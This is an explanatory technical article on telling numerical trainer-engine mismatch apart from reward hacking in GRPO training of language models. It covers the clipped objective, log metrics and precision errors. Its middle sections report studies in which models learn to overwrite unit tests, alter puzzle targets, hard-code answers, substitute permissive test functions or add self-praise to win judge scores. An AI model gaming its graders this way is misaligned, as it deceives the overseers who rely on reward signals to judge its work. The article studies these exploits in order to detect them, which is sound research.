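# Telling numerical faults from reward exploits in policy-gradient training of language models

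## What is being told apart, and what does a training run record?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a prompt, a program or a second model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Policy-gradient methods compute the change in the weights from those probabilities and the scores. Developers use them mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result.

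Engineers follow such a run mainly through the training reward, the average score at each step. When the reward jumps, stalls or collapses, the curve alone seldom shows why. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a collapse may come from badly tuned settings, a misspecified reward, reward hacking or numerical disagreement between two pieces of software, and such failures are "deeply entangled".

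### One training step

A training step begins in the rollout engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang that generates text fast. The engine samples several responses to each prompt in a batch. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced, the responses to one prompt form a group. The engine can also store each sampled token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token.

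A grader then scores every response. It may be a script that compares the final answer with a known one, a set of unit tests, or a model trained to predict human preferences. The score of a response has little meaning by itself, since some prompts are easy and others hard, so GRPO converts it into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Suppose two of eight responses are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight score the same, there is no difference between them to learn from, and the standard deviation is zero. In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists the resulting division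 by zero among the common silent bugs.

The last stage runs in the trainer, separate software built on a framework such as FSDP or Megatron. The trainer runs the same responses through its own copy of the model and recomputes the log-probability of each token. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the objective fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. This tends to make tokens more probable in responses with a positive advantage and less probable in those with a negative one. The trainer may make several such updates from one batch before it sends the new weights to the engine and the next step begins.

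### The clipped objective

GRPO takes its central formula from an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{mean}_i\ \text{mean}_t\,\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\Big]$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

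The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that they define.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and over the groups of responses sampled for them.
- $\text{mean}_t$ averages over the tokens of one response, and $\text{mean}_i$ then averages over the $G$ responses of the group.
- $C_{i,t}$ is the clipped term, the contribution of a single token before the penalty.
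- $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the $i$-th response, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything in that response before it.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood before the updates on this batch.
- $r_{i,t}$ is the update ratio, which equals 1 if the update has left the token's probability unchanged.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the permitted band, typically 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band by the nearer edge.
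- $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training began, and $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty.

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has passed the limit in the direction its advantage favors. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.3, the minimum selects the constant $1.2\,A_i$, which has no gradient, so the objective stops raising that token's probability. It likewise stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. If a token with a negative advantage has become more probable, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still lowers its probability. The clip fraction in a run's log is the share of tokens, or of whole sequences, that clipping affects.

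PPO uses the same clipped expression but computes the advantage differently. It trains a second network to predict the score from each position in the text and uses those predictions to give each token its own advantage, whereas GRPO uses one advantage for the whole response.

The penalty term compares $\pi_\theta$ with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by estimating the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Shao and colleagues compute this estimate for each token as $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$, which is never negative. Many current runs omit the penalty. The documentation of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source implementation, gives $\beta = 0$ as the default, and at that setting the software does not log the divergence.

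### Three distributions behind one symbol

The formula has a single $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but a real system has two. The engine sampled the tokens with one set of probabilities, and the trainer, given the same weights and the same text, computes slightly different ones because its numerical routines differ. A training log therefore draws on three distributions:

- $\pi_\theta$, the policy now being updated, as the trainer computes it;
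- $\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}$, the old policy as the trainer computes it;
- $\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}$, the old policy as the engine sampled from it.

The log-probability gap of a token is $\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}-\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}$, and the same comparison written as a quotient is the mismatch ratio. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep it apart from the update ratio and place it in front of the clipped term as a correcting weight. The product of the two ratios is the full change from the distribution that produced the token to the one under training:

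$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the engine samples a token with probability 0.50. The trainer, at the same weights, gives it 0.40, and after an update 0.44. The update ratio is 1.1, well inside the band, because the update made the token more probable under the trainer. The mismatch ratio is 0.8. The product of the two ratios is 0.88, so the token is still less probable than it was under the engine. An engineer who looks only at the update ratio would miss the mismatch.

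A configuration switch determines which ratio enters the loss. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes two modes of verl, an open-source training library. In decoupled mode, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, which takes an extra pass through the model, and the log can show the two ratios separately. In bypass mode, the trainer uses the engine's stored probabilities as the old policy. The denominator of the clipped ratio is then $\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}$, so a token can leave the band because of mismatch, the update or both. The companion guide, *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), adds that the library's diagnostic metrics have the same names in both modes but compare different pairs of distributions.

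| Entry in the log | What it compares or measures |
|---|---|
| Log-probability gap, mismatch ratio | Old policy in the trainer against old policy in the engine |
| Update ratio, clip fraction | Updated policy against old policy in the trainer (in bypass mode, in the engine) |
| `kl` in Hugging Face's trainer | Updated policy against the reference model |
| `rollout_corr/kl` in verl | Engine's policy against old policy in the trainer (in bypass mode, against the updated policy) |
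| Entropy | The policy's average uncertainty about the next token, with no second distribution |
| Gradient norm | The size of the update direction before any scaling or capping |
| Training reward | The grader's scores of the engine's samples |

The two rows labelled "kl" measure different things. One measures how far the policy has drifted from its reference model, and the other measures how much the trainer and engine disagree. The policy can drift far even when the trainer and engine agree bit for bit, and the reverse can also happen.

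In asynchronous systems, the engine keeps sampling with old weights while the trainer moves ahead, so the difference between their log-probabilities mixes numerical disagreement with the effect of stale weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the two exactly by having the trainer compute a third log-probability at the weights the engine used. Without that extra pass, the logged number is a log-probability gap in the strict sense only when the engine and trainer hold the same weights.

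Nothing in the table measures whether the responses do what the engineers wanted. The reward comes closest, but it is only as reliable as the grader. Besides its curves, a run usually leaves behind checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals, and the sampled responses, if someone has stored them.

### Four explanations of an odd reward curve

An optimization pathology is a fault in how the policy is updated, such as numerical error, stale data or oversized steps, that changes the reward without the model having found a loophole. For example, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the rollout engine. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the ordinary engine and reached 0.753 with one that matched the trainer bit for bit. Bookkeeping errors are also optimization pathologies. Lambert mentions code that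 attaches the reward to the wrong token, which makes the update wrong even though the grader judged correctly.

An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward from the grader without accomplishing the intended task, and "reward hacking" is the learning of such behaviour. For instance, a model asked to write a sorting function might instead print the outputs that the unit tests expect. The optimizer is working correctly in that case, because it makes a high-scoring response more probable, as the formula prescribes.

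Real learning can produce an equally abrupt curve. A model that begins to check its arithmetic before answering may gain many points within a few steps. An engineer who suspects a problem and rolls the run back loses that gain.

The remaining possibility is a fault in the grader or the environment that the policy has not learned to exploit. The machines that run the unit tests may time out under load and return zero for correct programs, or an update to the answer parser may start to reject fractions. The reward then changes even though the quality of the responses has not. A grader fault can become an exploit if it raises the reward. If a crashed test run counts as a pass, for example, the first crashes are accidents, but each earns a positive advantage, so training makes crashing programs more common and the policy comes to exploit the fault. A useful test for an exploit is whether the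 behaviour that triggers the wrong score becomes more frequent as training goes on.

These explanations call for different repairs. Lowering the learning rate, the factor that scales each update, is a reasonable response to steps that are too large, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes learning-rate scheduling as a remedy for the mismatch between trainer and engine. But a lower learning rate does not close a loophole in the grader. The exploiting response still scores above its group, so its advantage is still positive and the policy still moves toward it, in smaller steps. Repairing the grader corrects the scores, but the trainer still multiplies them by a gradient that does not fit the sampled data.

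Even among optimization pathologies, a wrong diagnosis matters because a correction that works for one fault can work poorly for another. Li and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and applied one correction, score centering, to two kinds of mismatch. When the engine ran at reduced numerical precision, the corrected runs ended at 46.5% test accuracy, the same as training without mismatch. When the engine's weights were stale, they ended at 12.2%, and a version that added importance weights ended at 32.0%. These were 40-step runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large systems.

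### When a reading discriminates

A reading helps to choose between two causes only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{optimization pathology})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{exploit})}$$

An engineer multiplies the initial odds between the causes by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose entropy falls sharply in 80% of runs with a pathology and in 80% of runs with an exploit. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same, and even a dramatic-looking fall in entropy doesn't help the engineer tell the two causes apart.

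Now suppose that another reading appears in 60% of runs with a pathology and 5% of runs with an exploit, a ratio of 12. If the engineer had thought an exploit three times as probable as a pathology, perhaps because the grader was new, the reading would make a pathology four times as probable as an exploit. The absence of the reading is weaker evidence. Its ratio is 40% to 95%, or about 0.42, which lowers the probability of a pathology from 25% to roughly 12%.

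A signal can reliably show that something is wrong and still have a ratio near 1. In the invented case, falling entropy would be such a signal if it occurred in very few healthy runs. Most published thresholds are likewise meant to show that something is wrong. Lambert's illustrative table lists a clip fraction of 5–30% as healthy and one of zero or above 50% as unhealthy, and Li's guide for verl gives a warning if the average mismatch weight falls below 0.5 or rises above 2. Neither source reports how often runs with a known exploit cross these thresholds, which is needed to calculate the ratio's denominator.

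Nobody has published such rates for most signals, and the evidence consists of a handful of runs in which the experimenters controlled the cause. The ratio is therefore more often a guide to reasoning than a number that can be calculated. Two ratios can be multiplied together only if the readings are independent given the cause. Entropy and the KL estimates come from the same token probabilities and often move together, so three simultaneous alarms may provide little more evidence than one.

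## How does an exploit take hold, and what trace does it leave in the logs?

An exploit usually starts when a few of the many thousands of sampled responses happen to score well without doing the task. When the grader returns only 0 or 1, the advantage of these responses has a simple closed form, which we can use to predict how fast the behaviour should spread and what the log should look like as it does.

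### How a rare success gains weight

Let $\hat p$ be the share of a group's responses that score 1. The group's mean is then $\hat p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) puts these into the GRPO formula and obtains one advantage for every success and another for every failure:

$$A^{+}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

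If exactly one of $G$ responses succeeds, $\hat p = 1/G$ and the successful response has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of 8, this is 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. Without division by the standard deviation, the success would have an advantage of 0.875, so normalization triples it.

Normalization favors rare successes less than this suggests, because it enlarges every group's advantages. In a group of eight responses, it multiplies advantages by between 2, when four succeed, and 3.02, when one or seven do. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured average multipliers of 2.84 on a harder set of prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of about 17%. The lack of competing successes has a larger effect. If four honest solutions accompany the exploit, five of the eight responses succeed and each gets an advantage of only 0.77, so the exploit has no edge over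 honest work. The exploit therefore gains most on prompts that the model cannot yet solve.

The group must also contain the exploit. If 1% of responses exploit the grader, a group of 8 contains at least one with probability $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%, and a group of 32 with probability 27.5%. A lone success has a higher advantage in the larger group, 5.57 against 2.65, but GRPO averages over the group, so its contribution is smaller, about 0.17 (5.57/32) against 0.33 (2.65/8). Averaged over all groups, including those without an exploit, the push toward the exploit is about 0.026 for groups of 8 and 0.051 for groups of 32, so quadrupling the group size roughly doubles the push if there are no honest successes.

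A toy model shows how the exploit grows from there. Suppose a single adjustable number $z$ sets the exploit's probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and every other response fails. With large groups, the expected GRPO gradient for $z$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\propto\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

The share of samples that use an exploit grows about 127 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. It takes longer to climb from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%, so the reward curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. Small groups prolong the first flat stretch because most of them contain no exploit.

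The same equation describes a model that learns a legitimate skill, since $p is only the probability of a score of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, GRPO settles at a higher success probability than the reference model had. "Success" in that proof also means only that the grader returned 1, so an engineer can't use the result to distinguish a legitimate skill from an exploit.

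An exploit can also stay too rare to grow. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies against language-model judges with known weaknesses, sampling responses in groups of 8. One policy without seeded exploits produced only 5 exploiting responses in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never took hold.

### What happens when every response succeeds

Groups in which every response scores the same carry no training signal, and they become common again when nearly every response uses the exploit. If responses are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group score the same with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives this probability as 85% for a success rate of 2% and groups of 8. The formula also gives 85% for a success rate of 98%.

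An exploit that goes from rare to universal should therefore leave a hump in the logged spread of rewards within groups. The standard deviation starts near zero, peaks at 0.5 when half the responses exploit the grader, and returns to zero. The hump is clearest if the model rarely solved the prompts legitimately beforehand and the exploit works on most of them. Otherwise, prompts reach the halfway point at different times, which makes the hump in the average lower and wider.

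The prediction for the gradient norm is weaker. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) factors the success rate out of the policy gradient for one prompt, which leaves

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[S\mid\text{success}]-\mathbb{E}[S\mid\text{failure}]\,\big\rVert$$

where $S$ is the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. The first factor rises and falls with the reward spread. The second depends on how differently successful and failing responses act on the weights, and it has no fixed size. The reward-driven part of the gradient must fade as the exploit saturates, but the formula does not say whether the norm will spike on the way.

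The spread of rewards within a group also commonly shrinks in healthy runs. In an ordinary GRPO run on the MATH dataset, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with no spread in 53.6% of early steps and 61.8% of late ones. A model that masters its training problems earns similar rewards on every attempt, as does one that has found a universal loophole.

If the run has a KL penalty, only that penalty still moves the policy on prompts the model always or never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished and the penalty dominated the update. A flat reward with a falling divergence from the reference model is therefore a sign of saturation, regardless of what the responses contain.

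### Which models learn the exploit

The arithmetic makes the starting rate important, and Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Countdown-Code*. They gave models a number puzzle in two program files. One file holds the numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression, and the other holds the test that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the training reward depends only on whether the returned test passes. A separate check against the original puzzle supplies a true reward that the optimizer never receives.

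Of eight off-the-shelf models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned the exploit. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have used the same loophole. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating.

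After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but exploitation emerged within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Contamination did not always lead to frequent cheating. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the experimenters removed the cheating examples and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. Since the loophole and the reinforcement learning were the same in both runs, this comparison ties the exploit to the contaminated examples.

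A second experiment trained three small models on 2,000 examples each and set the share that showed cheating at 5%, 10% or 20%. All three models were slowest to begin exploiting in the 5% runs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share changed only the timing, and every run ended at a cheating rate of about 80%. For the other two models, it also changed the final rate. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% in the 5% runs and at roughly 45–52% in the 10% and 20% runs.

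These results fit the account that an exploit starts as a rare behaviour and must be sampled before it can take hold. If a model cheated at the 1.2% rate of its fine-tuning data, about one in eleven groups of eight responses would contain a cheat. The fine-tuning also affected the form of the exploit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overwrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

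In the runs where cheating took over, the true reward levelled off or fell at about the time the cheating began, while the training reward kept rising. An engineer who saw only the training reward would have thought the run was going well.

### Dating the onset

Dating the start of an exploit requires a criterion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL in which they chose the loophole themselves. One language-model judge scores each response against a list of requirements, which gives a clean reward between 0 and 1. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 when it finds it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the sum. They used four features and two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench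 for medical questions, for a total of eight settings.

The onset is the first step at which two conditions hold together, after smoothing over five steps:

- The average gap between training reward and clean reward reaches a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- The shortcut appears in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the top-scoring responses, according to a pattern-matching program.

Each of the twelve pairs of thresholds gives a candidate step. Wang and colleagues take the most frequent candidate as the onset and report the earliest and latest as an interval. Because the bonus is always 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of responses received it. Both conditions therefore count the same feature, one with a language model and the other with text patterns, and requiring both protects against the errors of either detector. Neither condition requires the clean reward to stop improving, but in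 the six runs in which the model learned the shortcut, the clean reward leveled off or fell after onset while the training reward climbed.

As a check, five of the paper's authors independently labelled 120 responses from before, around and after the onset in four of these runs. They marked each response as showing no shortcut, an emerging one or a dominant one, without seeing the training step or the score. All five agreed on 85 of the responses, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.897. So readers who know which shortcut to look for can agree on whether it is present. The labellers were not asked to locate the onset, and their agreement gives little idea of how well they would recognise an unknown exploit.

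| Dataset and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite or reassuring tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

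The odds ratio in the last column compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each dataset, features with lower ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation that is consistent with how advantages work. A feature that happens to accompany good answers gains probability along with them, while one that accompanies bad answers has to overcome their negative advantages. The model never learned the shortcut in the two settings missing from the table, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because it was too rare in those domains.

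With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measures how much chance matters, using 325 runs on programming problems. In most runs, the prompt says that a function named `run_tests()` will evaluate the program but doesn't show the function, and the model can supply its own version that accepts anything. The paper defines onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled responses hack. The hacks counted include some correct programs that came with a sabotaged test, so this measure is slightly broader than exploitation in the strict sense.

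Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times with different random seeds. They split the ten runs into two sets of five and used the median onset of the exploit in one set to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. Because medians of five runs can differ this much, a difference between two single runs is weak evidence that a change of settings hastened or delayed the exploit. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, did better, with an average error of 11.3%. It tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other responses for every prompt and updates them after each simulated batch.

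The starting rate alone did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark than policies that hacked less. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that better reward specifications are only part of the answer and that the dynamics of training matter too. Two of the settings that Deng and colleagues varied bear on the mechanism:

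- **Group size.** More responses per prompt tended to bring the onset forward, as the amplification arithmetic predicts. But the runs with 64 responses per prompt also processed four times as many responses per step as those with 16, so the comparison does not isolate the size of the group.
- **Order of the prompts.** Training on easy prompts first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard prompts then come late and together, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Four curricula that they chose with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, relative to four simpler orderings.

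Training on one prompt also affects the model's behavior on others, because all prompts share the model's weights. In a second environment, the grader accepted programs that passed the examples in the prompt but failed on other inputs. At first, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. This is probably because a particular bug earns reward on one problem, while hard-coding works on nearly all of them, so each success with hard-coding makes it more likely on other problems too.

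Onset steps from different papers are not comparable because papers define onset differently. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* defines it as a hacking rate five percentage points above the rate at step 0 at two consecutive evaluations, so that a judge's initial mistakes are not counted as hacking. A threshold of half of all responses would put onset much later. Even within CHERRL's fixed-format run on VerInstruct, the choice of thresholds moved onset from step 301 to step 443.

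### Which curve shapes are specific to exploits

Real learning can produce jumps as sudden as those that engineers most often associate with exploits. In one of the clear exploits from CHERRL, the share of HealthBench responses with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models were trained on program-writing puzzles and on simulations of bouncing balls, and the share of fully passing programs stayed low for a long time before rising sharply. The same pattern appeared in two model families, at 4 and 14 billion parameters.

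A pass rate is a grader's score, so the curves alone cannot rule out a loophole. But there is a theoretical reason to expect curves of this shape when a model is learning the task legitimately. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses tasks that need chains of correct steps. It proves that when the difficulty levels are far apart, reward on each harder level stays near zero for a long time, then rises rapidly as the model masters that level. Before the rise, the few rewards come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach the model little.

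A lasting upward jump in reward is still some evidence that an optimization pathology isn't the only cause. For the reward to rise and stay up, the updates must be moving the policy toward what the grader scores highly, and a serious numerical fault tends to prevent that. The jump is therefore more useful for telling an exploit from a pathology than for telling an exploit from real learning.

Exploits can also spread slowly, and one that is hard for the model to carry out can look like steady improvement in the logs. In the fixed-format run on VerInstruct, the shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and changing the size of the bonus hardly altered the pace. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow rise to the difficulty of producing the format. When they asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the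 other three features in 95% or more.

Early saturation doesn't reliably identify an exploit either. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a small model was supposed to write 20-character summaries and lost a point for every character above or below that length. Within the first 1% of a pass through the data, the reward and its spread both went flat. The model was writing 256 characters of random numbers every time, which scored −236 when the best possible score was 0. Because every response scored the same, the advantages were zero, and the small KL penalty then pulled the policy back toward the reference model. The model had settled on a very low score, so it hadn't exploited the reward, although the post calls this reward hacking. The spread would have looked the same if every response had scored well. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by the level of the reward, provided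 they know what a good score would be.

Scores can form two clusters, one near the top of the scale and one near the bottom, when only some responses use an exploit. The same pattern appears on any task that a model solves some of the time. In the programming runs of Deng and colleagues, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing its tests, so a correct solution and a response that sabotaged the tests both scored 3.5 and can't be told apart in a histogram of the scores.

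A reward peak above the highest score that honest work can earn is stronger evidence of an exploit. In CHERRL the clean reward is at most 1, so any response with a total of 1.3 must have collected the bonus. Most graders have no such visible ceiling, but an engineer can create one by including a few tasks with no valid solution. If a response passes one of those tasks, the grader is wrong, and reading the passing responses can show whether the policy has learned to cause the error.

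## What does a gap between the trainer's and the engine's log-probabilities show?

The log-probability gap is the difference between the log-probabilities that the trainer and the engine compute for the same text. A loophole in the grader distorts the reward curve but has no direct effect on this gap. If both programs hold the same weights, the gap should be zero. In practice it almost never is, so an engineer needs to know what size of gap is ordinary, what makes it grow and how much damage it can do.

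### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Between 256 and 512, BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only even numbers. 256 + 1 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Software for language models usually keeps running sums in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

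The trainer and the engine add in different orders partly because they use different kernels, the low-level routines that run on a GPU. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that engines tend to use libraries built for fast generation, such as FlashInfer, which trainers can't use. Even a shared kernel can give different results. Some kernels let parallel threads add to a sum in whatever order they finish, so the result varies between runs. Others give the same result for the same batch, but they split the work into tiles whose size depends on how many responses the GPU is processing. The engine also generates a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole response in parallel, and *Beyond Precision* notes that this alone changes the sequence of operations.

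Lower precision in the engine widens the gap. Li and colleagues measured a log-probability difference of about 0.02 per token (roughly 2% in probability) when the engine stored its weights in FP8, an 8-bit format. With a BF16 (16-bit) engine, the numerical difference stayed below 0.001.

In mixture-of-experts models, the trainer and the engine can also disagree because they run different parts of the model. The layers of these models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding error can change which one runs, and the difference then passes through every later layer. Yu and colleagues compared the two programs' raw output scores on a mixture-of-experts model and on a dense model, which has no experts. The dense model's differences were small and bounded, as rounding would produce. Most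 of the mixture-of-experts model's differences were also small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

Some errors in the logged gap have nothing to do with arithmetic. Li and colleagues list two that an engineer can rule out first:

- **Reported probabilities.** In top-p sampling, the engine discards the least probable tokens and rescales the rest before it draws one. If it reports the probabilities from before the rescaling, the log hides part of the real gap. When the discarded tokens held 5% of the probability, the hidden part is about 0.05 on every token, more than the gap from FP8. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in an early report on the mismatch, found that vLLM's v1 engine didn't directly return the probabilities it had sampled from, and they patched it to do so.
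- **Token boundaries.** If the trainer receives text instead of the engine's token numbers, it may split the text into different tokens. The two log-probabilities then belong to different tokens, and their difference has no useful meaning.

### Why the mean, the maximum and the tail need separate curves

Let $\delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}-\log\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}$ stand for the gap of the token at position $t$. A batch contains many thousands of these values, and software has to condense them into a few curves. The simplest summary, the signed mean, is a poor measure of size because positive and negative gaps cancel. Its expected value is minus a KL divergence:

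$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t]=-\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}\big)$$

For small gaps, the magnitude of the signed mean is about half the average squared gap. If typical gaps are 0.1 in either direction, the signed mean is only about −0.005.

Positive and negative gaps don't cancel in the mean of $|\delta_t|$, but a few extreme tokens hardly affect it. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found a small mean in every batch, while the largest gap came close to 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In a 32-billion-parameter dense model, Yao and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave probability 1 and the trainer gave probability 0.

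A disagreement between the trainer and the engine can change the text. In one response to a competition problem, the engine wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At the word "that", the trainer's most likely continuation, with probability 0.56, was a colon and a line break, which would have ended the clause after "states". Most of the other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both programs.

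*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes how a single token of this kind can spoil a response. During reinforcement learning of a multimodal model, a sampled token could have a probability above 0.4 in the engine but only about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average. Such a token is noise to the trainer, which would almost never have produced it. The rest of the response builds on that token, so the error also affects text on which the two programs otherwise agree.

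Averaging over tokens can hide a large gap at a single token. Suppose one token has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, a difference of 0.39, and every other token has a difference of 0.001. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the one token raises the mean difference from 0.001 to about 0.0014. In a response of 8,000 tokens, the mean is about 0.00105, a change too small to notice on a chart. The token's log-probability gap is $\log(0.01/0.4)$, or about −3.7, which stands out in a plot of the largest $|\delta_t|$.

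Corrections, like the charts, can miss an extreme token. The LongCat team warns that methods that act on whole responses may fail because the many normal tokens average out the extreme one. In the 1,000-token example, the extreme token changes the geometric mean of the mismatch ratios by only 0.4%. Two kinds of importance weighting delayed the instability in the LongCat runs by a few steps. The team then filtered on the difference in probability at each token, which targets the tokens it blamed for the instability.

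The maximum gap in a batch depends on a single token, and it tends to rise when responses get longer because the batch then contains more tokens. A count of responses with large gaps is steadier. The LongCat team plotted the number of responses in each batch with at least one token whose trainer and engine probabilities differed by more than 0.4. This number rose together with entropy and the gradient norm, while the reward declined. The correlation doesn't show which of these changes came first.

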